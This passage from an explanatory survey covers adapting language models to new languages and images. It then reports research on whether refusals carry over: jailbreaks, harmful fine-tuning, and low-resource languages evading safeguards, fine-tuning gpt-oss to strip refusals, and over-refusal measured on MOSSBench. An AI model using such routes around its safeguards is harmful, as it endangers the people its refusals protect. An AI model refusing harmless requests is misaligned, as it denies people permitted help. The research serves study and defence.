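Large corpora can also contain many translations that nobody deliberately collected. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) examined the training data of Google's PaLM and counted about 6.6 million parallel texts for French, 5.8 million for German and 28,000 for Tajik.

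### What the 40-example result means

Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, got a similar effect from only 40 non-English examples, but they started with PaLM 2, which had already been pretrained on hundreds of languages. The 12 languages in their main experiments were all among the 50 most common in its pretraining data.

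Replacing 40 of about 4,600 English instruction-and-answer pairs with examples in 11 other languages clearly improved the tuned model's answers in those languages. In a second experiment, tuning only on English, Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili also improved answers in the six languages left out, including Hebrew and Hindi.

Researchers scored a model in a language such as Hebrew by comparing its answers with those of a model tuned entirely in that language. A score of 50% meant that the two models' answers were equally good. Models tuned on four languages scored almost 50% on average in languages missing from their tuning data.

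PaLM 2 also replied in the language of the request after tuning on any single language, including English. It didn't have the fault that Kew and colleagues had to correct in Llama 2, so the 40 examples must have improved something other than the choice of language. The experiment shows how little data it takes to improve a multilingual model, but it isn't evidence that 40 examples would do the same for a mostly English one. The two studies are easy to confuse, and *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), a paper on multilingual reasoning, swaps their findings in its literature review.

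Shaham and colleagues found no significant link between how common a tuning language was in pretraining and how much tuning on it helped the model in other languages. This is compatible with the work of Kew and colleagues, who studied how much of the pretraining data was in the language the model had to answer in. A rare language may be as good as a common one for teaching a model to follow instructions, although a model still can't write well in a language that hardly appeared in its pretraining data.

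### How many tokens a word takes

When the model doesn't know the language well enough, developers can continue its pretraining. The cost depends partly on the tokenizer's fertility, which is the average number of tokens it uses per word. For a text of $W$ words and a tokenizer with fertility $f$, the standard estimate of training computation becomes

$$C \approx 6NfW$$

so doubling the fertility doubles the cost of reading the same text.

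Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026), in *From Zero to Hero*, measured this for Armenian before choosing a model to adapt. The last column multiplies their figures by the 789 million words in their collection of Armenian news:

| Tokenizer | Tokens per Armenian word | Tokens in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Their own, built from Armenian news | 1.48 | 1.2 billion |
| Gemma 4 | 4.15 | 3.3 billion |
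| Qwen3.5 | 5.31 | 4.2 billion |
| Llama 3.1 | 12.22 | 9.6 billion |

Computers store each Armenian letter as two bytes, but a Llama 3.1 token covers only 1.16 bytes of Armenian on average, so the tokenizer splits most letters in half. When people use the model in Armenian, each message also takes up more of the model's input and needs more computation. Arakelyan and colleagues chose Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, because its tokenizer handled Armenian best among the models they considered.

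The obvious remedy is to add whole Armenian words or syllables to the vocabulary, but each new token needs an embedding that the model has never used. Arakelyan and colleagues tried adding 8,000 and 16,000 tokens to a smaller Gemma 4 model, starting each new embedding as an average of existing ones. They compared the models by bits per byte:

$$\text{bpb} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

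Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens of a test text and $B$ is its length in bytes. The measure is lower when the model predicts the text better. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens allows a fair comparison between models with different vocabularies.

The original model scored 0.448. Training on 2 billion tokens lowered the score to 0.387 with the old vocabulary but raised it to 0.628 and 0.651 with the two larger ones. The new tokens made the model worse at Armenian than it was before training, even though 2 billion of the longer tokens should cover more text. Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that the new embeddings displaced combinations of old tokens that the model already handled well, and that it had too little training to recover. They did not test better ways of choosing the new embeddings' starting values, and a larger vocabulary might still help with longer training.

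### Ten billion tokens for Armenian

For their final model, Arakelyan and colleagues kept Gemma 4's vocabulary and trained its 4B-class version on 10 billion tokens. The mixture was 69% Armenian news, 20% English web text, 5% program code and 6% mathematics and science problems. Most of the problems were Armenian translations, and the rest were the English originals. Training took about ten hours on 128 H100 data-centre GPUs. That is roughly 1,250 GPU-hours, nearly 80 times as many as tuning Llama 2 took, and would cost about $3,750 at $3 per GPU-hour.

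The model already had considerable ability in Armenian before any extra training, despite what the paper's title suggests. It chose the grammatical Armenian sentence over an ungrammatical one 98.9% of the time, and it answered 61.9% of the questions correctly in Belebele, a reading test with four options per question.

| Armenian test | Gemma 4 before | News, higher learning rate | News, lower learning rate | News and problems, lower learning rate |
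|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 98.9% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Reading (Belebele) | 61.9% | 40.7% | 55.0% | 71.6% |
| Regional knowledge (INCLUDE) | 41.6% | 33.5% | 43.6% | 45.6% |
| School and university subjects | 34.3% | 27.2% | 31.0% | 33.7% |

Training on news slightly improved the model's grammar but damaged its reading comprehension and most of its knowledge, even with English text in the mixture. A lower learning rate avoided about two-thirds of the loss in reading comprehension. Replacing a small share of the news with worked problems raised the reading score above its original level.

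It isn't clear why the problems helped so much, because they differ from news in both content and form. They are questions with answers, much like the tests. On SynDARin, another set of Armenian questions, the model had to write its answer in a required format, and its score rose from 4% to 92%. Guessing in the right format would have scored far more than 4%, so much of that gain must have come from learning how to format an answer. Arakelyan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to such practice, but they have not yet trained a comparison model on problems in a different format. They also ran each version only once.

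The price of the GPU time doesn't include the cost of producing the translated problems. Arakelyan and colleagues used one commercial model to translate 373,000 English problems, and the final run used about 30% of them. A second model solved the Armenian versions to check that the answers had not changed. Two native speakers examined 300 of the translations and judged 299 valid. Other developers' models did much of the expensive work, as they did for Baseten's projector.

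### Chichewa, Māori and Inuktitut

Chichewa, spoken in Malawi, and Māori have much less written text online than Armenian. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) added them separately to Gemma 3, another multilingual Google model. They chose Gemma 3 because, when several models translated English sentences into Chichewa and back, its results were closest to the originals.

The training mixtures contained just 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori. Each was one-third real text in the language, one-third machine translation from English, and one-third English. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the Chichewa mixture for four passes takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly 1/2,000 of the compute Meta used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

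The 4-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 40.0 to 51.8 in Chichewa and from 36.1 to 47.7 in Māori. Its Chichewa score was then slightly higher than the unadapted 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3's. English scores did not fall.

Most of the tests were machine translations, however, and so was part of the training data. On two tests that people had translated, the model gained 4.5 and 7.2 points in Chichewa, less than its overall gain of 11.9. In Māori it gained 6.5 and 13.3 points. Some of the Chichewa improvement may therefore come from the model getting used to machine-translated text, but its gains on the human-translated tests show that it also learned more Chichewa.

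Zamir and colleagues also tried LoRA. The Chichewa score was 43.6 at rank 64, the setting Kew and colleagues had used, and 49.6 at rank 512, compared with 51.8 from training every weight. These results fit the idea that teaching a model a new ability takes a larger change than eliciting one it already has. A small change was enough to make Llama 2 answer in Swedish, which it already knew, but the Chichewa model had to learn many new words and patterns. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and tests.

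Some languages have too little text even for this. Zamir and colleagues consider direct training infeasible below about 5 million words, and say that models trained on so little produce unintelligible output. For Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada, they instead trained a small translation model, partly on the records of Nunavut's parliament, and used it to translate multiple-choice questions into English for a large model to answer. This raised accuracy by 14.6% for GPT-4o and 11.5% for GPT-5, compared with asking the questions in Inuktitut.

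Translation needs no access to the large model's weights, and neither did the picture descriptions that Huang and colleagues passed to a text-only model. But any mistake in the translation carries over into the answer.

### Shared concepts and the pull of English

Training on Spanish conversations can improve a model's answers in Swedish, perhaps because language models store much of what they learn in a form that several languages share. The OLMo-7B study found signs of this when the model recalled facts in languages in which those facts rarely appeared in its training data.

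*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* summarises two studies from 2025. Schut, Gal and Farquhar used the logit lens, which turns a model's intermediate vectors into words as if they were its final output. They found that models such as Llama 3.1 route concepts through a space centred on English, even when the prompt is in another language. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it combines parts that work across languages with parts specific to each language. English often prevailed when languages competed.

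If a model's best reasoning runs through English, training that rewards only correct answers could push it to reason in English whatever language the user writes in. The paper tested this with reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had translated into five languages. During training, the model wrote several solutions to each problem and earned a reward for correct answers. These are some of the results before and after training:

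| Model and language | Correct answers | Words of reasoning in that language |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, Ukrainian | 7.4% → 45.2% | 75.8% → 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |

The paper calls this switch "cross-lingual collapse". It was worst in OLMo 2, a model trained mostly on English. The other two models largely kept to Chinese and Japanese, but each collapsed in either Ukrainian or Thai, which have less text online.

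A small advantage for English is enough to start the process. Suppose that a model makes a tenth of its attempts in English and the rest in Ukrainian, and that 70% of the English attempts succeed, compared with 50% of the Ukrainian ones. If each round of training taught the model to copy only its successful attempts, the ratio of English to Ukrainian would grow by a factor of 70/50, or 1.4, per round. After ten rounds, about three-quarters of the attempts would be in English. Real training is more complicated, but the paper describes the same kind of feedback.

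Qwen2.5 continued to reason in Korean when it was trained on easy problems. Adding harder problems cut the share of Korean words in its output on the easy test from 94% to 15%, while its accuracy on a harder test rose from 27% to 47%.

Developers can prevent most of the drift into English, but this lowers accuracy. In the Ukrainian experiment with Llama 3.2, making the model's sampling less random kept about 80% of its reasoning in Ukrainian, but accuracy was 64 to 66% instead of 71%. An extra reward for staying in Ukrainian also prevented drift but reduced the gain. Better answers don't always require a switch to English, however. Llama 3.2 gained 16 points in Thai while 84% of its words remained Thai.

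These results support the idea that a model can apply much of its reasoning skill to problems in any language it can read. After the collapse, Llama 3.2 could still understand a problem in Ukrainian and apply what it had learned in English. It did better once it wrote its reasoning in English, which shows that a model can read a language without reasoning equally well in it. The main experiments used models of at most 3 billion parameters, though the paper reports the same trade-off in larger ones.

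### Adding a language by merging weights

Continued pretraining can damage a model's other languages and its behaviour as an assistant. Zamir and colleagues repaired much of this without further training, by combining the weights of three models:

$$M = G_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(G_{\text{chat}} - G_{\text{base}}) + \beta\,(E - G_{\text{base}})$$

$G_{\text{base}}$ is Gemma 3 after pretraining and $G_{\text{chat}}$ is Google's tuned version of it. $E$ is the Chichewa model, which Zamir and colleagues had also tuned on instructions. Each bracket is the change one kind of training made to the weights, and the two constants set how much of each change to keep. Adding the changes makes sense only because both models started from the same base, so a given weight plays a similar role in each.

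They tried different proportions of the two changes. Adding more of the Chichewa change improved answers in Chichewa up to a point, but gradually made answers in English worse. The best balance was 60% of the Chichewa change and 40% of Google's. The merged model kept most of the gains in Chichewa and recovered nearly all of Gemma's ability in other languages. It also recovered most of the performance that the Chichewa-trained model had lost on English tests of bias and toxicity.

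The same arithmetic could in principle combine a new language with vision. Tuning a language model on images also changes its weights, and a developer could add that change to the one from language training. Zamir and colleagues did not try this, and two changes that work separately may interfere with each other. A model like Baseten's has no visual change to add, because its language weights were never changed. A developer who changed those weights to teach it a new language would need to check that the projector's image vectors still worked with the new weights.

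## Whether safety training carries over to images and new languages

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Most of it uses text, and much of that text is English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English.

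When a developer adds image input or another language, the model's refusals can fail in two ways. The new training can make the model answer requests in English text that it used to refuse. The model can also keep refusing requests in English text but rarely refuse the same requests when they are given as a picture or in Tajik. Baseten's version of GLM-5.2 can't have the first problem, because its language weights never changed, but that doesn't establish whether it refuses harmful requests given as pictures.

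### How further training damages refusals

In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) compared three early vision models with the language models they were built from. They asked each model 40 questions on prohibited subjects, once plainly and once with each of four jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around refusals. The vision models received every version twice, once with a relevant picture and once with a blank one. The researchers labelled all 1,800 answers themselves.

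All three vision models gave harmful answers more often than the original language models. For LLaVA-1.5, the increase was 6 percentage points on the plain questions and 27.5 points with the jailbreaks. With 40 questions, a 6-point increase is only two or three answers, so most of the evidence of damage comes from the jailbreaks. Pantazopoulos and colleagues suspect that the models partly forgot how to refuse while learning about images, and suggest including examples of good refusals in the image training.

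Deliberately harmful training data can do much more damage. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images, on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers. They then asked it ordinary questions on other subjects. Another model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 100, and only the worst of three attempts counted. At LoRA rank 128, the average score was 71 on questions with images, up from about 1 before fine-tuning, and 41 on text-only questions.

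At rank 8, the tuned model scored 39 with images but only 1 on text (higher is worse), so a text-only test would have missed the damage. This result doesn't show that images always make a model behave worse, because all the harmful training examples contained images and the model may have learned to misbehave mainly when given one. The two sets of test questions also differed. The paper also reports a score of 39.12 for a mixture with only 10% harmful data. The rank-8 result has the same score and margin of error, so one of them may be a copying mistake.

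Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject lowered the score from 71 to 41. Adjusting the model's internal vectors while it ran lowered it to 50 at best. The experiment measured harmful answers to innocent questions, not whether the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and few developers would choose the bad data it used. It is better evidence of how far the effects of a small amount of bad data can spread than of what happens when someone adds vision in the usual way.

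### Refusing the caption but describing the picture

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested refusals of text and images on matching content. They collected 20,531 pictures of pornography, blood, insulting gestures, alcohol, cigarettes, guns and knives, and had a model write a caption for each. They gave three vision models either the picture or its caption and asked for a description of the toxic content. They also gave the captions to the original language models. A further model judged whether each reply was toxic, and any reply that was not counted as a successful defence. These are the averages over the seven categories:

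| Vision model | Captions, original language model | Captions, vision model | Pictures, vision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral 7B) | 33.8% | 33.0% | 0.9% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna 7B) | 23.5% | 22.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat (Qwen 7B) | 75.9% | 74.6% | 4.6% |

Vision training hardly changed how the models responded to captions. InstructBLIP's language model was frozen, so its drop of 0.7 points gives a rough idea of the noise in the test, and the other two models' drops were not much larger. Pantazopoulos and colleagues did find damage, but most of it appeared only with jailbreaks. Vision training may therefore make a model easier to jailbreak even if it still refuses plain requests as before.

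The models almost never refused when given pictures. The absolute refusal rates are a poor measure of danger, since there is nothing wrong with describing a cigarette. A caption also names the object, which the model would otherwise have to notice in the picture. But these models could describe the pictures, so failing to see the object can't explain most of the difference in refusals between captions and pictures.

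Xu and colleagues traced refusals of text prompts to particular layers, where words such as "sorry" suddenly become much more likely. They argue that in those layers, a picture's vectors are too far from those of a caption with the same meaning to trigger a refusal. When they trained a vision model with related text as a guide, to bring the vectors of pictures and captions closer together, its refusals carried over to pictures even though the training included no examples of refusing one.

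*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports a similar split in ten vision models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Much of each model's refusal behaviour depended on 48 to 130 neurons (individual units of the network) that responded to harmful text. When a harmful picture came with an innocent question, the picture largely failed to trigger the models' safety mechanism.

### What all pictures have in common

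A model that doesn't refuse an unsafe picture may still represent it differently from a safe one. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, looked for this difference using a direction that they had found from text alone. They gave each model harmful and harmless text requests and kept the harmful ones it refused and the harmless ones it answered. For each request they recorded $h$, the vector at the last token of the prompt in a given layer. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

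$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{ref}} - \mu_{\text{acc}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{ref}} - \mu_{\text{acc}} \rVert}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the average vector for refused requests and $\mu_{\text{acc}}$ is the average for accepted ones. The dot product $h \cdot \hat d$ measures how far a new input lies in the direction of refusal.

D'Incà and colleagues first tried moving each picture's vector further along $\hat d$ in proportion to this score. In most layers, the models then refused unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, so the direction carried over from text. But they also refused many safe pictures, as many as 96.4% in one layer of Gemma 3.

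The cause was a component that all pictures share, whatever they show, and that happens to point towards refusal. To estimate it, they fed each model $N$ images of random colours, which have no subject, and averaged the resulting vectors. They then subtracted that average from the vector of every real picture:

$$\mu_{\text{neu}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{\text{neu},i} \qquad\qquad h_c = h - \mu_{\text{neu}}$$

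A two-dimensional example shows why this helps. Suppose that the text vectors, centred separately from the images, average (2, 1) for refused requests and (−2, 1) for accepted ones. The refusal direction is then (1, 0), and a vector's score is its first number. Suppose also that the random-colour images average (5, 3), a photograph of a stabbing has the vector (6.5, 4) and a photograph of a picnic has (4, 4). The photographs' scores, 6.5 and 4, are both positive, so strengthening them would push both photographs towards refusal. Subtracting (5, 3) moves the stabbing to (1.5, 1) and the picnic to (−1, 1), so only the stabbing is still on the side of refusal.

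The finished method changes a vector only if its centred score is positive. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the rule is

$$\bar h = \begin{cases} h + r\,\hat d & \text{if } h_c \cdot \hat d > 0 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the distance from $h_c$ to the nearer of the two text averages. In the example, the stabbing is 0.5 away from the average refused request. The method moves it by 0.5, which puts it exactly on that average, and leaves the picnic where it is.

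D'Incà and colleagues asked five models to caption 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe pictures. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I am sorry":

| Model | Unsafe pictures refused, before → after | Safe pictures refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% |
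| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% |

Without the subtraction, Molmo2 refused 97.1% of unsafe pictures but also 99.2% of safe ones. The method needs no harmful pictures and no training. It also worked on video, but unevenly. On harmful videos paired with innocent requests, refusals rose from 28.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% for InternVL3.5.

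Four of the models kept their scores on MMMU, the college-level test. Qwen3.5 fell from 50.8% to 38.2%, losing a quarter of its correct answers. The paper attributes this to "modest over-refusal", but the loss is serious. Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of the safe pictures in the captioning test, so a low rate of needless refusals on one kind of request doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

The shared component explains why a simple attempt to strengthen refusals goes wrong. It explains less about why the unmodified models refuse so few pictures, because on its own it should make them refuse more. Perhaps later layers learn to reduce its effect during vision training. Whatever the reason, the models' internal vectors distinguish safe from unsafe pictures well enough to be useful, but the models mostly don't use this information.

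### Training models to refuse, and the price in needless refusals

Whether a model refuses can also depend on the form of the answer requested. Many vision models can mark something in a picture with a point or a box, a task known as grounding. A software agent may then click on the spot, or a robot may move towards it. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair used the same picture and question, but one asked for an answer in words and the other for a point or box.

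On average, five models refused 62.9% of directly harmful requests when the answer was in words, but only 19.4% when the answer was a location in the image. The rates were 75.9% and 16.7% for questions that invited a stereotype about someone in the picture, and 43.8% and 12.7% for robot hazards. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the five, refused 93.6% of the directly harmful requests when answering in words and 74.1% when giving a location. VisionReasoner writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its reasoning supported refusing 64.5% of the stereotype questions, but it then marked a person or group in more than 99% of them.

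Shayegani and colleagues then trained two of the models further, leaving the encoder and projector frozen. Each version's training data contained only 120 to 300 refusals, along with 1,400 to 2,200 harmless requests with normal answers and 1,548 ordinary grounding examples. They also left out parts of this data to see which ones mattered. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on directly harmful requests, and on MOSSBench, a test of needless refusals:

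| Safety data used | Harmful requests for a location, refused | Harmful requests for words, refused | Harmless requests refused (MOSSBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.7% | 78.0% | 15.3% |
| Both forms | 96.5% | 92.9% | 24.7% |
| Answers in words only | 1.8% | 86.5% | 27.3% |
| Locations only | 94.2% | 95.6% | 55.0% |

Training a model to refuse in words did not improve its refusals of requests for a location, but training it to refuse requests for a location also improved its refusals in words. The comparison is uneven because the locations-only data had 100 refusals and the words-only data had 20. But those 20 were enough to raise refusals in words, so the small number alone is unlikely to explain the lack of transfer.

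The harmless examples also have to match the form of the request. Without harmless examples that asked for written answers, the model refused more than half of the questions in MOSSBench, which ask for them. When Shayegani and colleagues removed all the examples meant to prevent needless refusals, the model refused every harmless grounding request in their stereotype test.

When the training data included both forms, the gains extended to robot hazards, which the training had not covered. Refusals of these rose from 4.9% to 68.9%, while the model's accuracy at ordinary grounding did not change. The model also needlessly refused about nine more of every hundred MOSSBench questions. Two earlier training methods caused much larger increases, raising a related Qwen model's refusal rate on MOSSBench from 21% to 64% and 95%.

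Instructing a model to refuse is easier than training it to, but it worked less well here. One system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request, told Qwen3-VL to refuse harmful requests and gave it dummy coordinates to return when it refused. The model refused more of the directly harmful grounding requests, but still only 39.5% of them. It also needlessly refused 43.7% of harmless questions in the same domain, up from zero.

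### Refusals in other languages

Refusals are more likely to carry over to new languages than to images, because most models were trained on at least some text in the languages people use with them. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave three open-weight models the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten most common languages, 78.9% in the middle seven, and 43.9% in the rarest six, which included Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba.

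The drop depended heavily on the model. Between the most common and the rarest languages, the refusal rate fell from 85.6% to 28.8% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 94.5% to 70.3% for Gemma 2 9B. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) reports that the larger Qwen2.5 14B failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These figures include every reply that isn't a refusal, so some of the Tajik replies may have been too confused to help anyone.

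Krasnodębska and colleagues counted only replies that were actually harmful. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 0.6% of harmful requests in English and 34.6% in Latvian. The gap was much smaller for the 70-billion-parameter version, whose rates were 3.3% and 5.6%.

Government institutes that tested models together also found fairly small gaps. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) covers two open-weight models in ten languages, with people checking the answers. Safety in the other nine languages was within about 10 to 15% of the English results, though some answers began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. One of the models was a larger Gemma 2. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had also done well in Swahili, refusing 86.2% of harmful requests, compared with 22.9% for Qwen. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in a small joint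 test of AI agents, safeguards in English were only slightly stronger overall than those in other languages, and sometimes weaker.

When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. To find out which, Aziz and colleagues calculated a direction from harmless to harmful requests in the ten most common languages, much as D'Incà and colleagues did with refused and accepted text. They then scored requests in the other languages by how far they lay along that direction. In most of these languages, a harmful request had a more than 85% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one. But scores were lower overall in the rarest languages, so many harmful requests scored below the range in which the models refuse. Images have the opposite problem, because the component they share raises the scores of safe and unsafe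 images alike.

The remedy is again to correct for the shift. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each of the six rarest languages to set a new threshold, then adjusted the vectors of requests on either side of it. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and needless refusals from 9.8% to 12.7%. When they set the threshold without examples in the target language, Llama 3.1 became worse at telling harmful from harmless requests. The method had correctly flagged about two-thirds of the harmful requests that Qwen still answered, so poor recognition was only part of the problem.

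*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) concluded that a refusal direction from one language with good safety training works in the others. Ivanova later found that how well it works varies by language. Strengthening the English direction in Qwen2.5 14B cut the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

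### English-only safety training

To see how far refusals spread from a single language, Krasnodębska and colleagues started with versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals other developers had removed. They then trained these models to prefer refusals, using either 2,889 English examples or the same number in each of 12 European languages. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer. The larger languages are English, German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, and the smaller ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian:

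| Safety training | 8B, larger languages | 8B, smaller languages | 70B, larger languages | 70B, smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The paper concludes that training on English examples alone is not enough. That holds for the 70B model, which still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian after English-only training. But the 8B model did better in the smaller languages with English alone, and in both models the English examples removed most of the harmful answers in other languages. The original Llama models already refused most harmful requests in these languages, so the English examples may have restored a tendency to refuse that the models still partly had. A model with no earlier safety training might have learned less from them.

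Multilingual safety training doesn't have to cause many needless refusals. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) describes training aimed at the parts of a model that several languages share, with needless refusals staying close to the original rate. Leaving out the less common languages gave consistently worse results.

### Whether abilities carry over more readily than refusals

These results suggest that abilities may carry over to new inputs more readily than refusals do. The evidence from images is consistent with this. Xu and colleagues' models could describe a gun in a photograph but almost never refused to do so, and VisionReasoner often concluded that it should refuse but answered anyway.

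Images don't allow a fair comparison of how well abilities and refusals carry over, because vision training typically contains hundreds of thousands of examples of describing pictures and answering questions about them, but very few of refusing. Developers train the abilities directly on images and rely on the refusals to carry over from text. When Shayegani and colleagues added a few hundred refusals, the models also learned to refuse requests involving new kinds of harm.

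Languages allow a more even comparison, because a model may have had little training of any kind in Swahili or Amharic. Aziz and colleagues also tested their models' general knowledge with multiple-choice questions in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba. Gemma 2 scored between 23% and 29%, about what guessing among four options would give, yet it refused between 67% and 86% of harmful requests in the same languages. Recognising a request for a weapon takes less understanding than answering an exam question, but these results are the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true.

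*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), which studied Hausa, a major West African language, similarly found that safety training tended to teach models which requests to refuse more easily than it taught them the Hausa needed to apply that distinction well. A model can then refuse a request because it hasn't understood it. Qwen2.5 7B may have done this in Yoruba, where it refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones. In Swahili, Gemma 2 refused only 1% of harmless requests, so its high refusal rate for harmful ones did reflect a distinction between the two.

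Llama 3.1 8B's ability to answer requests carried over to Latvian better than its refusals did. It could write Latvian well enough to give a harmful answer to a third of the harmful requests, while in English it refused nearly all of them. Whether abilities or refusals carry over better varies with the model and the language, and a low refusal rate is most worrying where the model can still write a useful answer.

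## What a safety test before release can show

Refusal rates measured in English text are a poor guide to how a model will respond to Latvian or to a photograph. The tests developers run before release to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network have a similar weakness. Each score applies to the model in one set-up, and users can choose a different one after release.

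### One score, many possible set-ups

A set-up includes the weights, the inputs and tools the model has, its instructions and the number of attempts it gets. The number of attempts alone can change the score a lot. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety tests of Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. On one multi-step biology task, Beam averaged 27.9% per attempt, but 51.6% when only the best of three attempts counted. The higher score required no change to the model, though a real user would have to recognise which attempt was best.

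Write $s(c)$ for the model's score on a test of dangerous ability in set-up $c$, and $k(c)$ for the cost of getting from the released model to that set-up. A test before release usually measures $s(c_0)$, where $c_0$ is the model as the developer ships it. The risk from someone with budget $B$ depends instead on the best score in any set-up that person can afford:

$$s^*(B) = \max_{k(c)\,\le\,B} s(c)$$

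This can't be lower than $s(c_0)$, because using the model as shipped requires no extra resources. It can be much higher if a change requiring few resources adds an ability or removes a refusal.

A developer who keeps the weights private can limit the available set-ups and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Neither is possible once the weights are public. But private weights don't remove the problem entirely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an attack that used fine-tuning to undo the safeguards of Llama 2 and of GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI never released. Users can also give a model picture descriptions or translations without fine-tuning it.

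Nobody can test every modification. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists eight kinds of tampering, from fine-tuning to merging a model with another one. Each kind can be used or not, which gives 256 combinations. Testing those in ten languages, with and without images, takes 5,120 set-ups, without counting different choices of training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats how to choose which modifications to test as an unsolved problem, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes rigorous worst-case estimates as equally unsettled.

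A safety test can't cover every possible modification, but that is a poor reason to test only the shipped version. Many modifications make little difference. Reflection AI tested two compressed versions of Beam, which refused or redirected 88.5% and 89.7% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% for the full model. The list of cheap changes most likely to add danger is fairly short: removing refusals, training on the dangerous subject, adding tools or new kinds of input, and allowing more attempts.

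Developers can therefore make the most worrying changes themselves and test the result. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls for testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". The main question is then what range counts as reasonable.

### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for the worst case

OpenAI tried this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had skilled engineers, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of GPU time. The team further trained a nearly finished version of the 120-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, using the same software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

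The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. With a little adjustment, this training brought refusals close to zero without harming the model's general abilities. For biology, they also gave it a web browser and trained it on specialist questions, including some that required finding mistakes another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 practice challenges.

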